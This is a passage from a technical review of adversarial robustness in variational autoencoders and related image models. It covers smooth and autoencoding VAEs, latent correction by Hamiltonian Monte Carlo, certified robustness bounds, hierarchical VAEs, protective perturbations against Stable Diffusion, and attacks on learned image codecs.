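| Model | MNIST, 1 | MNIST, 3 | MNIST, 5 | Fashion-MNIST, 1 | Fashion-MNIST, 3 | Fashion-MNIST, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| beta-VAE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| TC-VAE | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
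| Smooth encoder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Coupled autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The models in the bottom three rows, whose training directly ties related inputs together, did much better than those that only reshape the distribution of codes. The coupled autoencoder needs only a single-step attack for each training image, and the group reports that a training iteration of the smooth encoder takes about twice as long.

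Saseendran and colleagues conclude that a VAE can be made more robust without reducing image quality. They base this on the FID of newly generated images, which was better than the ordinary VAE's on all four datasets they tried. But FID doesn't measure how faithfully a model reconstructs a given input, and they warn that very strong coupling would damage the reconstructions. They also can't guarantee that the results would hold against new kinds of attack.

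### Re-encoding the model's own pictures

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), by the group that developed the smooth encoder, examines whether a VAE can encode the pictures that its own decoder produces. Encoding a decoded picture should return roughly the original code, but the group found that an ordinary VAE doesn't do this consistently, even for typical pictures. This supports the view that the encoder makes mistakes, since it gives poor codes to some images that no attacker has altered.

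The autoencoding VAE trains on a chain that alternates between decoder and encoder, and its objective rewards codes that the encoder can recover from their decoded images. The same method can repair an already trained VAE without the original training images, because the decoder generates new ones.

Kuzina and colleagues reprinted the group's results for both remedies on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST in which each digit has one of seven colours. The attacks targeted a digit classifier trained on the latent codes, and the columns give the L-infinity radius:

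| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 0.1 | Accuracy, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Smooth encoder, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Smooth encoder, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The number after each smooth encoder apparently gives the radius used in training. If so, the first encoder lost all its protection when the attacker used twice that radius. It had learned to be stable only within the region that training covered. The autoencoding VAE had no fixed radius, and its accuracy declined more gradually.

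The models with these accuracies reconstructed their inputs much less accurately than an ordinary VAE, if the published errors are right. The listed mean squared error is about 1,370 for the robust models and 261 for the ordinary VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the original figures and contacted the group that published them. The two groups may also have used different models and test procedures, so it is unclear how much reconstruction accuracy the robust models lose.

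### Correcting the code before decoding

Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained VAE unchanged and correct the code of each incoming image. They hypothesize that an attacked image's code lies where the true posterior has little mass. If so, a search guided by the decoder should find a better code.

Write x′ for the image the system receives, which may have been attacked. The search should favour codes with a high value of p(x′ | z)p(z), which is proportional to the true posterior. The method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape with height

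U(z) = −log p(x′ | z) − log p(z)

Good codes are in the valleys. The procedure is:

1. Run the encoder on x′ and draw a starting code z.
2. Draw a random momentum m from a standard Gaussian, with one number per code coordinate.
3. Subtract half a step of the slope from the momentum, move z one step along the momentum, and subtract another half step of the slope at the new position. Do this 20 times.
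4. Compare the total energy, U(z) + ½‖m‖², before and after. Keep the new code if the energy fell. If it rose by an amount h, keep the new code with probability e⁻ʰ, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2, 500 times for MNIST or 1,000 times for Fashion-MNIST.
6. Decode the final code.

The paper prints the momentum term with a minus sign, which would move the latent code towards less probable regions, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

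The encoder supplies only the starting point of the search for a latent code. An attack on the encoder makes that starting point a bad one, but the search objective depends on the decoder and the received image x′, which still looks much like the original. The decoder usually can't reproduce the perturbation, so the codes that best fit x′ should be close to those that fit the original.

The group also proved an upper bound on the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the distribution of corrected codes for the attacked image and the encoder's distribution of codes for the original. The bound has three terms. One shrinks as the search gets longer, another shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller, and the third is √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior for the original image. If D is 2 or more, the third term is at least 1, so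 the bound guarantees nothing. The theory explains why the correction could work, but experiments are needed to measure how well it does.

### Results of the correction

Kuzina and colleagues made untargeted attacks on the encoder at L-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.2, then compared the attacked and original reconstructions with MS-SSIM. For the beta-VAE and TC-VAE they trained models with beta at 2, 5 and 10, and reported the most robust:

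| Model | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.2 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| VAE with correction | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| beta-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| beta-VAE with correction | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| TC-VAE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| TC-VAE with correction | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The correction helped every model, and on MNIST it helped the ordinary VAE so much that a higher beta was no longer an advantage. The gain was even larger on ColorMNIST, where the ordinary VAE's score rose from 0.36 to 0.96 at the smaller radius. On Fashion-MNIST the gain was only 0.07 at each radius, and the individual scores had standard errors of 0.03.

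The correction also lowered the reconstruction error on unaltered images, from 579 to 478 on MNIST and from 814 to 764 on Fashion-MNIST. This is expected because the search looks for a code that reconstructs the image better than the encoder's initial code does.

The correction reduced the accuracy of a classifier on the latent codes from 0.90 to 0.76 on unaltered MNIST digits and from 0.78 to 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST, although the abstract states that performance on unattacked inputs doesn't fall. On ColorMNIST, digit accuracy dropped from 1.00 to 0.42. Accuracy probably fell because the group trained the classifier on the encoder's means, whereas the correction returns a random code from a different distribution. Training the classifier on corrected codes might recover some of the lost accuracy, but would require running the search on the whole training set.

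Under attack at radius 0.1, the correction raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.25 on MNIST and from 0.00 to 0.14 on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it gains 17 percentage points on attacked images and loses 14 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 45 percent of incoming images are attacked. On Fashion-MNIST the threshold is about 61 percent. The correction is much more useful for a system that reconstructs images than for one that classifies their codes.

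The search also slows encoding. An MNIST digit took 0.0001 seconds to encode without the search and 0.05 seconds with 500 steps. Most of the benefit came within the first 100 steps, which took 0.01 seconds, so a shorter search may be enough. For a much larger VAE trained on celebrity faces, encoding an image took 0.4 seconds without the search and 63 seconds with 1,000 steps.

In the story of the kitten picture, the sender would have to run the correction, because the search compares each candidate code with the image and the receiver gets only the code.

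### An attacker who knows about the correction

In the main experiments, the attacker knew the encoder but not the correction. Kuzina and colleagues justify this because the correction uses the decoder, which an attacker may not have. This justification is weak for a compression system, where everyone who opens the pictures needs the decoder.

They therefore ran a separate test in which the attacker maximised the distance between the corrected codes of the original and altered images. The reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the inputs were, so the attack failed. The attack moved the reconstruction far only at radii so large that it changed the digit itself.

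The search should provide some resistance to attack. Suppose it always found the code whose picture is closest to the received image, and the model could produce only two digits, whose pictures are 10 apart in L2 norm. An attacker would need a perturbation with an L2 norm of at least 5 to make the other digit a closer match, but an L-infinity radius of 0.1 allows at most 2.8. A real model can also produce pictures in between, so a smaller perturbation could still cause partial damage, but the attacker can no longer exploit an encoder that maps a slightly changed image to a distant code.

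However, the test doesn't show that a better attack would fail. The correction uses new random numbers each time, so the gradient can change direction from one step to the next. An attacker can reduce this problem by averaging gradients over many runs of the correction. The step that accepts or rejects a code also hinders the attacker, because its yes-or-no outcome provides no useful gradient. Both obstacles make the search for an attack harder without necessarily making the model safer. Kuzina and colleagues used only projected gradient descent and suggest that future work try more sophisticated attacks that adapt to the defence.

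Later evidence supports that caution. The stronger search by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues outperformed standard attacks by a much larger margin on a beta-VAE with this correction than on the same model without it. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* had already warned in 2021 that better attacks might defeat training-based defences for VAEs, as they had defeated seemingly strong defences for other models.

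### Why the results for beta and total correlation disagree

Willetts and colleagues found that penalising total correlation made VAEs much harder to attack, and Khan and Storkey found that raising beta made the encoder less sensitive. But when Kuzina and colleagues tested both changes on Fashion-MNIST in 2022, neither improved the reconstructions.

The choice of score explains part of the conflict. In the 2021 experiments by Kuzina and colleagues, the latent score improved while the reconstruction of the attacked image stayed just as bad. The same can happen with Khan and Storkey's spectral radius and with the attack loss that Willetts and colleagues plotted.

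Whether a defense succeeds also depends on the attack's goal. Willetts and colleagues used targeted attacks, which a model can resist by returning a blurred face that resembles nobody. Under the untargeted attacks of Kuzina and colleagues, the same output would count as damage.

The values of beta also differ. Kuzina and colleagues probably selected models with beta = 2, because the reconstruction errors listed beside their robustness scores match those models. Willetts and colleagues used values up to at least 20. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because Kuzina and colleagues also trained models with beta = 5 and 10 and would have selected one of those if it had been more robust.

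The comparison by Saseendran and colleagues helps because it includes Fashion-MNIST and scores the pictures themselves. At an L2 radius of 1, the beta-VAE gained 0.08 over the ordinary VAE and the TC-VAE gained 0.11. At a radius of 3, which is close to the largest L2 norm that Kuzina and colleagues' smaller radius allows, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06. Gains this small could easily go undetected in an experiment with standard errors of 0.03. The studies also used different architectures and attacks. Saseendran and colleagues used fully connected networks for this dataset and maximised the change in the output, while Kuzina and colleagues used convolutional networks and maximised the change in the code.

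The dataset may also matter. The chairs and 3D faces that Willetts and colleagues used are computer renderings that vary smoothly in a few respects, such as viewing angle, so a strongly regularised VAE can still describe them well. Fashion-MNIST has several classes with nearly the same outline, such as pullovers, coats and shirts. A penalty that makes the encoder less sensitive could also pack the codes of these classes closer together, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the attack as easy as before.

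The beta and total correlation penalties probably protect simple VAEs slightly, but the effect shrinks as the perturbation grows and is not visible on some datasets. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison under common conditions. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked both kinds of model in 2025, but to compare attacks rather than to test whether the penalties help. A direct test would involve training both kinds of model over the same range of beta on the same datasets, attacking each image with several objectives and restarts, and keeping the most damaging result.

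## Guarantees that hold for every small perturbation

A test of a defence covers only the attacks that somebody ran. The stronger search by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues showed that a better attack can do much more damage to a defended VAE. The same problem affects learned image compression, where *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) points out that nobody knew how robust an earlier defence was against attackers who adapt to it. The defence's good results might have come from gradients too uninformative to guide an attack.

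A successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, because it shows that the model can't withstand every perturbation of that size. A certificate gives a lower limit. It is a proof that the model withstands every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no search has found.

### What a guarantee can promise when the output is random

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same for every perturbation within some radius. A VAE's reconstruction can't be guaranteed to stay the same, because almost any change to the input changes it a little, and the encoder's noise changes it even without an attack. A guarantee for a VAE therefore has to specify how much the reconstruction may change and the probability that it stays within that limit.

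Camuto and colleagues call a model f r-robust to a perturbation η of the image x if

P( ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ ≤ r ) > ½

A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the reconstruction of the mean code, which is a fixed picture. The margin R is the largest L2 norm such that the VAE is r-robust to every shorter perturbation.

"More likely than not" is a weak guarantee. If 40 percent of the random codes give a reconstruction outside r, a system that encodes the attacked picture five times will produce at least one such reconstruction 92 percent of the time. The definition also works with a higher probability threshold.

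The distance r can't be too small, or the noise alone would break the condition. Camuto and colleagues derive a minimum r of √(2 tr Σ), where Σ is the covariance of the noisy reconstructions. They describe this minimum as necessary, but their proof shows only that a larger r is sufficient. For a single pixel with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the formula gives a minimum of 1.41s, but r = 0.68s is enough to cover more than half of the draws.

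### A margin from the encoder's noise and slope

For an encoder that outputs a Gaussian with independent coordinates, the theorem by Camuto and colleagues is

R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

up to terms that become negligible for small perturbations. The quantities are:

- σ_min, the smallest standard deviation of any code coordinate
- p, the probability that the unaltered image's reconstruction falls within r
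- Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0 for 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9)
- ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives of the encoder's mean at x

The proof assumes the worst possible decoder, in which a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction with the least noise separates the latent codes that give acceptable pictures from those that give bad ones. If a share p of the noisy codes is on the good side, the boundary is σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) away from the mean. Moving the mean that far puts half of the codes on the bad side. A small perturbation η moves the mean by at most ‖J‖‖η‖, where J is the Jacobian, so η must have a norm of at least σ_min Φ⁻¹(p)/‖J‖ to do this.

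Suppose σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖ = 2. The boundary is 0.128 from the mean, so the margin is at least 0.064. A perturbation of size 0.064 changes the pixels of an MNIST digit by a root-mean-square of about 0.6 grey levels out of 255.

With five times as much noise and the same p, the margin would be 0.32. But more noise also spreads out the reconstructions, and if that lowered p to 0.6, the margin would fall back to 0.063. With no noise, the bound is zero, because nothing else in the formula limits how abruptly the decoder can change.

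Halving every derivative in J doubles the margin. The theorem's bound is conservative because its norm adds up the encoder's sensitivity in all directions. The largest stretch factor of J, which also appears in the pullback metric, would work in place of that norm. For a code of 20 numbers, this could enlarge the bound by a factor of up to 4.5.

The theorem assumes that the second derivatives of the encoder's mean are finite, and it treats the encoder as linear around the image. If the encoder is flat near x but steep slightly further away, the computed margin would be too large. For piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations, the linear approximation is exact as long as the margin stays within one linear piece, which would need to be checked. The theorem also assumes that the attack doesn't change the encoder's standard deviation. Finally, p has to be estimated from samples.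 *Position* (2025) describes classifier certificates that have nearly the same formula and use a lower confidence limit for the probability. A strict certificate for a VAE would need one too.

Camuto and colleagues compared the bound with margins estimated by attack. They first limited the perturbation norm to 10, then lowered the limit until the attacks no longer pushed most reconstructions beyond r. Over five networks and 25 images, the bound rose almost in proportion to the estimated margin and seemed fairly tight. When they added a constant of up to 1 to the encoder's standard deviation on MNIST, the estimated margin grew, as the theorem predicts. They didn't test the Jacobian separately, because penalising it directly made the VAE worse at generating images. Raising beta changed both the standard deviation and the Jacobian in the helpful direction.

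### Limiting the slope of both networks

The theorem describes an already trained VAE. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* sets the level of robustness before training by capping the Lipschitz constants of the networks. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of input change. Because this limit holds for all inputs, the proof doesn't need a linear approximation.

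Let a be the decoder's constant and b the constant of the encoder's mean. Fix the encoder's standard deviations, and write ‖σ‖ for the L2 norm of the list of them. This time the guarantee compares two random reconstructions, one from the original and one from the attacked image, and requires them to be within r with probability greater than m. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The decoder enlarges distances by a factor of at most a, so the reconstructions are within r whenever the codes are within r/a.
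2. The attack moves the mean code by at most b‖η‖. With the noise included, the average squared distance between the two codes is at most b²‖η‖² + 4‖σ‖².
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the codes are more than r/a apart is at most this average divided by (r/a)².
4. Setting that probability to 1 − m and solving for ‖η‖ gives the margin.

R ≥ √( (1 − m)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

A second bound, from the tail of the chi-squared distribution, is sometimes larger, and the certificate uses the larger of the two. A version for encoders that learn their standard deviations also requires a Lipschitz constant for the standard deviations. The printed formula for this version has 4‖σ‖ where the proof has 4‖σ‖², which makes the margin too small when ‖σ‖ is below 1.

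To enforce the caps, training repeatedly adjusts each layer's weight matrix so that the matrix doesn't stretch vectors in any direction. The activation function sorts values in small groups, which doesn't increase distances either. Each layer then multiplies its output by a fixed factor. With three layers and a cap of 5, the factor is the cube root of 5, about 1.71.

### Certified radii and what they cost

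The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks and codes of 10 numbers, with r = 8 and m = 0.5. In every case, the margin estimated by attack was larger than the certified one, as it should be. These are the L2 radii that the theorem gives for ‖σ‖ = 0.1, with two stricter settings for comparison:

| Lipschitz constant of each network | r = 8, probability above 50% | r = 4, probability above 50% | r = 8, probability above 99% |
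|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.223 | 0.106 | 0.127 |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.020 | none |
| 12 | 0.036 | 0.010 | none |

The largest radius, 0.223, covers any perturbation that changes each pixel of a digit by at most 2 grey levels. Kos and colleagues' successful latent attacks on MNIST had a mean norm of 2.96, 13 times as large. So the certificate does not cover attacks of the size that most studies use.

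The constrained VAEs withstood larger perturbations than their certificates cover. In the paper's examples, attacks with a norm of up to 3 ruined the reconstructions of a standard VAE, but those of the constrained one held up. Part of the gap between certificates and attacks may come from attacks that missed the worst perturbation. The rest comes from looseness in the bound, mostly due to the Lipschitz constants. With both constants at 5, the proof has to allow for a 25-fold enlargement of the perturbation, though the real network may never enlarge one that much. Because of this allowance, even a perfect treatment of the noise would raise the radius only to about 0.32.

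Tighter caps on the Lipschitz constants made reconstructions worse. On MNIST, the log-likelihood of the reconstructions fell as the estimated margin grew. Constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Lower values degraded the reconstructions too much, and higher values left the VAE about as easy to attack as a standard one. The constrained VAEs also spread their codes far beyond the prior, probably because a decoder whose output can't change quickly needs distant codes to produce different images. If the decoder's constant is 5, two digits that are 10 apart in pixel distance need codes at least 2 apart. Raising beta reduced this spread.

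The choice of r matters even more than the radius. Turning 64 black pixels white changes an image by a distance of 8. The 20 white pixels that turned a 3 into an 8 in the earlier example changed it by only 4.5, so a guarantee with r = 8 doesn't rule out a change of digit. A guarantee with r = 4 would rule out that particular change, but the radius falls by more than half.

### Certificates from sampling

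*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) avoids Lipschitz constants and works for networks of any design. It makes many copies of the input, adds separate random noise to each, and passes them all through the model. It then outputs the result with the smallest median distance to all the others, so a few bad results can't shift the output far.

For the certificate, Kumar and Goldstein draw up to a million further noisy copies of the image and measure how large a ball around the output must be to contain most of the results. If the attack radius is twice the noise's standard deviation, the ball must contain about 98 percent of them. An attack within the radius can reduce this share, but not below 55 percent. Because more than half of the attacked image's noisy copies still give results inside the ball, its output stays nearby. With their approximation, the output can move by at most three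 times the ball's radius.

They certified L2 perturbations of up to 1 for convolutional autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR10. The certificate holds with 99 percent probability over the sampling, and certifying each image took one to three minutes. To cover a perturbation of norm 1 at this ratio, the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white, so the model has to learn to reconstruct images from very noisy inputs. They measured the distance between outputs by total variation, which compares differences between neighbouring pixels and ignores a uniform change of brightness, so these radii are not directly comparable with those in the table.

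Kumar and Goldstein also certified an image generator with 128 by 128 pixel outputs, but only against changes of at most 0.05 to its latent code. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters an input picture.

### Tighter and larger certificates

Recent work on classifiers suggests that much of the looseness is avoidable. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates how steep a network is near each input instead of everywhere, and its mean certified radius was 6.14 times that of a simple global bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lowered the certified Lipschitz constant of a CIFAR10 classifier from 35.45 to 13.58. If a VAE's certified radius of 0.223 grew by a factor of 6.14, it would become 1.37, or about 12 grey levels. The gain might be smaller for a VAE whose layers already have tight caps.

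The closest recent certificate for a compression model covers only the decoder. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) study an autoencoder that sends CIFAR10 pictures by radio. They bound how bad the picture can get when the received code lies anywhere in a region around the transmitted one. Their program computes upper and lower limits for each layer of the decoder in turn, which uses more detail about the network than a single Lipschitz constant does.

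With ordinary training, the guarantee for the largest decoder, which has 143,400 parameters, was useless because the certified limit on average pixel error was above 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant cut that constant from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified limit then fell to 0.08 on the cleanest channel tested, but only to 0.85 on the noisiest. The penalty also lowered picture quality by 2 decibels, which corresponds to about 59 percent more squared error.

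In a test with real radios, the worst error in 300 transmissions was 0.082, against a certified limit of 0.128. No attacker chose the disturbances, so the test doesn't show how close an attack could get to the limit. The certified region extends three standard deviations along each axis, which includes 99.7 percent of the noise on that axis, but a code with 512 axes stays inside the region on all of them only about a quarter of the time.

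No certificate from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover a VAE whose input image an attacker can alter. The method of Le and colleagues could be part of one, but it would first need a bound on how far an altered image can move the code. The region of possible codes would also have to be small enough for the bounds on the decoder's output to remain useful.

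## Larger models: deep hierarchies and the autoencoders inside image generators

Much of the evidence so far comes from pictures of 784 pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, contains an autoencoder that handles pictures with a thousand times as many values. An attacker could benefit from spreading a perturbation over more pixels, but larger pictures also make a perturbation harder to find.

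### Attacking a VAE with many layers of codes

A hierarchical VAE divides its code into groups, and each group depends on the groups above it. With three groups, where z₃ is the top one, the encoder's distribution is

q(z₃ | x) · q(z₂ | z₃, x) · q(z₁ | z₂, z₃, x)

The top groups of latent variables tend to determine the broad features of the picture, such as the pose of a head, and the lower groups add detail. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues attacked an NVAE trained on CelebA faces. For each attack, they searched for a perturbation with a norm of at most 1 that brought a face's codes in the top groups close to those of a target face. They left out the lower groups, assuming that these hold details specific to one picture, which are of little use for imitating another. The lower groups of an NVAE also contain many more numbers, so they could outweigh the top ones if the attack summed the differences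 over all groups.

These are the average MS-SSIM scores:

| Top groups attacked | Altered input and original | Their reconstructions | Attacked and target reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With up to four groups, the reconstruction was closer to the target than to the original and took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile. The lower groups didn't correct the error, although the encoder computes them from an input that still shows the original face. The attack was weaker with eight groups.

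The sample has only 45 attacked images (15 faces with 3 targets each), and the paper reports no measure of spread, so the differences between one, two and four groups may be due to chance. The paper also gives no reference score for unrelated faces.

Attacking only the top groups isn't always best. Willetts and colleagues found that matching all layers worked better on their Seatbelt-VAE. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also attacked all layers of codes together in their untargeted attacks on the NVAE. An untargeted attack can benefit from spoiling the details as well as the broad features.

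Kuzina and colleagues computed an anomaly score by replacing the encoder's distribution with the prior for some of the lower groups of latent variables. The altered faces scored as more anomalous than real ones no matter how many groups they replaced. A system could use this score to reject altered faces, at least until an attacker searches for changes that also keep the score low.

### Image generators that work on codes

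A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. This takes a lot of computation on full-size pictures, so a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion runs these steps on an autoencoder's code, which the decoder then turns into a picture. The original Stable Diffusion encoder reduces a 512 by 512 colour picture from 786,432 values to 16,384.

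This autoencoder is a VAE with extra training terms for realistic detail. Its KL term has a very small weight, so it is comparable to a beta-VAE with beta far below 1. In experiments on small images, Khan and Storkey found that such models were the most sensitive.

People can feed an existing picture to the generator in two ways. To edit a picture, they encode it, add some noise to the code and let the model remove the noise while following a text prompt. To imitate a person or an artist, they continue training the denoising network on the codes of a few pictures. Either way, a perturbation that shifts the code affects every later step.

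Owners use PhotoGuard, Glaze or Mist to exploit this weakness and protect their pictures from editing or imitation. Some tools push a picture's code towards that of an unrelated picture, while others are designed to increase the denoising network's errors. The owner is technically the attacker here, and the person copying the picture can respond by changing the model.

### How protective perturbations work

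Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAT* that these perturbations work mainly by distorting the code. They protected photographs with nine methods, most of which change each pixel by at most 16 grey levels, and made noisy copies with the same limit. All nine methods moved the code further than the noise did. The comparison slightly favours the protective methods, because after clipping the noise has only about 72 percent of the largest L2 norm the limit allows, while optimised perturbations often come closer to that maximum.

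Their stronger evidence comes from retraining the autoencoder. They added small sets of trainable weights to the encoder, the decoder or both, and trained them for 1,000 steps to reproduce the protected photographs accurately. They then trained the generator to imitate each person, and multiplied the rate at which its pictures contained a detectable face by the similarity of those faces to the real person. Averaged over the nine methods on five people from CelebA-HQ, the scores were:

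- 0.35 without retraining the autoencoder
- 0.36 after retraining only the decoder
- 0.55 after retraining only the encoder
- 0.63 after retraining both

Retraining the decoder alone leaves the distorted codes unchanged, so the generator still learns from them. The result supports the group's explanation. The table has no score for unprotected photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the protection remained. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also supports this explanation, reporting that attacks were much less effective when the search couldn't use the encoder's gradients.

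Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, examined 24 protective methods and found that the codes of protected pictures remained very similar to those of the originals. This seems to conflict with the finding of Peng and colleagues, but both can be true because *VOID* measured the angle between codes, while Peng and colleagues measured distance relative to random noise. For example, if a code of length 10 moves by 3 at a right angle, its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.96, even if noise would have moved it by only 1.

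Qiu and colleagues also report Lipschitz constants for five encoders from the Stable Diffusion family. For the mean of the code, the constants range from 0.63 to 0.88, which they interpret as damping the perturbation. But these constants limit the total length of the change, which is spread over fewer values in the code than in the picture. The original encoder has a constant of 0.675 and its code has 48 times fewer values than the picture, so the root-mean-square change per value can still grow by a factor of about 4.7.

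The constants for the standard deviation were about eight times as large on average. VOID exploits this by increasing the encoder's noise, and it also interferes with the text prompt's guidance. It raised the average FID of the imitations to 365, against 113 for the best earlier method, so they looked much less like real pictures. Camuto and colleagues had traced most of the damage in small VAEs to the mean. The standard deviation may matter more in these larger encoders, but VOID's overall score doesn't separate the effect of the added noise from that of the interference with the prompt.

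### Retraining the encoder to resist perturbations

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder once, instead of adapting it to particular protected pictures. For each training image x, ten steps of projected gradient descent find a perturbation of at most 8 grey levels per pixel that maximises

MSE(x̂c, x) + λ · LPIPS(x̂c, x)

Here x̂c is the reconstruction of the altered image. Training then adjusts the encoder to minimise the same quantity plus a penalty:

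α · ( ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖log σ² − log σ₀²‖² )

Here μ and σ are the new encoder's outputs for the unaltered image, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the original encoder's. The penalty keeps the codes compatible with existing generators. The decoder doesn't change, and training takes 5,000 batches of 20 images. The resulting model is called SRL-VAE.

On unaltered ImageNet photographs, PSNR rose from 23.53 to 24.48 decibels, a reduction of about 20 percent in squared error. FID improved from 3.71 to 3.09, but LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. The changes were similar on COCO, a second set of photographs.

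To test robustness, the researchers edited 100 pictures with and without protective perturbations and compared the results. A lower FID and a higher CLIP similarity, which compares the content of two pictures, mean that the perturbation had less effect:

| Perturbation | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | CLIP, original encoder | CLIP, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
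| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

They also tested SRL-VAE against Nightshade, which plants altered pictures in a generator's training data so that a prompt for a cake, for example, produces a car. SRL-VAE kept the attack's success rate low even when the perturbations reached 15 grey levels, almost twice the limit used in training.

The Glaze perturbations came from the official Glaze program, so they were not designed against the new encoder. A harder test would optimise every perturbation against SRL-VAE itself, as an attacker with its weights could.

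The SRL-VAE paper presents these results as evidence that robustness need not reduce quality. SRL-VAE improved on the original encoder in most respects, but its ablations still show a trade-off. Without the penalty on changes to the code, PSNR on COCO rose to 26.55, but LPIPS worsened to 0.23 and FID to 15.46. That pattern suggests blur, which also accompanies robustness in small VAEs. A smaller α improved reconstructions of PhotoGuard pictures, with a PSNR of 28.4 at α = 0.001 against 27.2 at 0.01, but the researchers chose 0.01 to preserve quality on unaltered pictures. The ablations also lack an encoder trained for the same number of steps on unaltered images, so some of the quality gain may come from the extra training alone.

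### Learned image compression

The compression systems that Kos and colleagues imagined in 2017 now exist. A learned codec has an encoder and a decoder like a VAE's, but it rounds the code and stores it as a file. Its training objective balances reconstruction error against file size, where file size plays the role of the KL term. JPEG AI is the first international standard for such codecs. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, notes that an attacker can try to distort the picture, enlarge the file, or both.

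*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025) compared ten types of codec, including JPEG AI, under eight attacks. Codecs built on generative models, including the hierarchical VAE QRes-VAE, were among the easiest to damage. Average damage also tended to increase with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Many of the models are variants of the same design, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

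Within each family, the variants that compressed most were the most robust, but they also blurred pictures more. Compressing more resembles raising beta, since both put more weight on limiting the information in the code. The ranking of families also depended on the attack. MBT-2018 resisted attacks on picture quality well but was the most vulnerable to attacks on file size.

Targeted attacks don't scale up easily. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make four codecs return a chosen photograph at 768 by 512 pixels. Ordinary projected gradient descent, which works on 28 by 28 digits, failed. A codec reproduces almost any input faithfully, so at first the gradient adds a faint copy of the target to the picture, and the codec returns the blend. To do better, the search has to find a narrow region where the codec amplifies the perturbation.

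Large steps help the search find this region, but they also carry it back out. Liang and colleagues therefore halved the step size after each fifth of the run. With changes of up to 0.10 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions reached a PSNR of 18.3 to 23.2 decibels against the target, depending on the codec. This means typical errors of 31 to 18 grey levels, small enough for the target's overall structure to show. The runs took between 1,500 and 40,000 steps, whereas untargeted attacks usually need tens to hundreds. The attack also enlarged the files, which a system could detect. With changes of up to 0.08, one codec used 0.99 bits per pixel instead of 0.11.

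In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, untargeted perturbations of up to 16 grey levels reduced the average PSNR of five codecs to 9.90 decibels, a typical error of 82 grey levels. The paper's defence resembles the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correction. Before saving the file, the sender adjusts the encoder's input to reduce both the file size and the error in reproducing the picture they received. A single large step was usually enough, whereas Kuzina and colleagues used hundreds of steps on small images.

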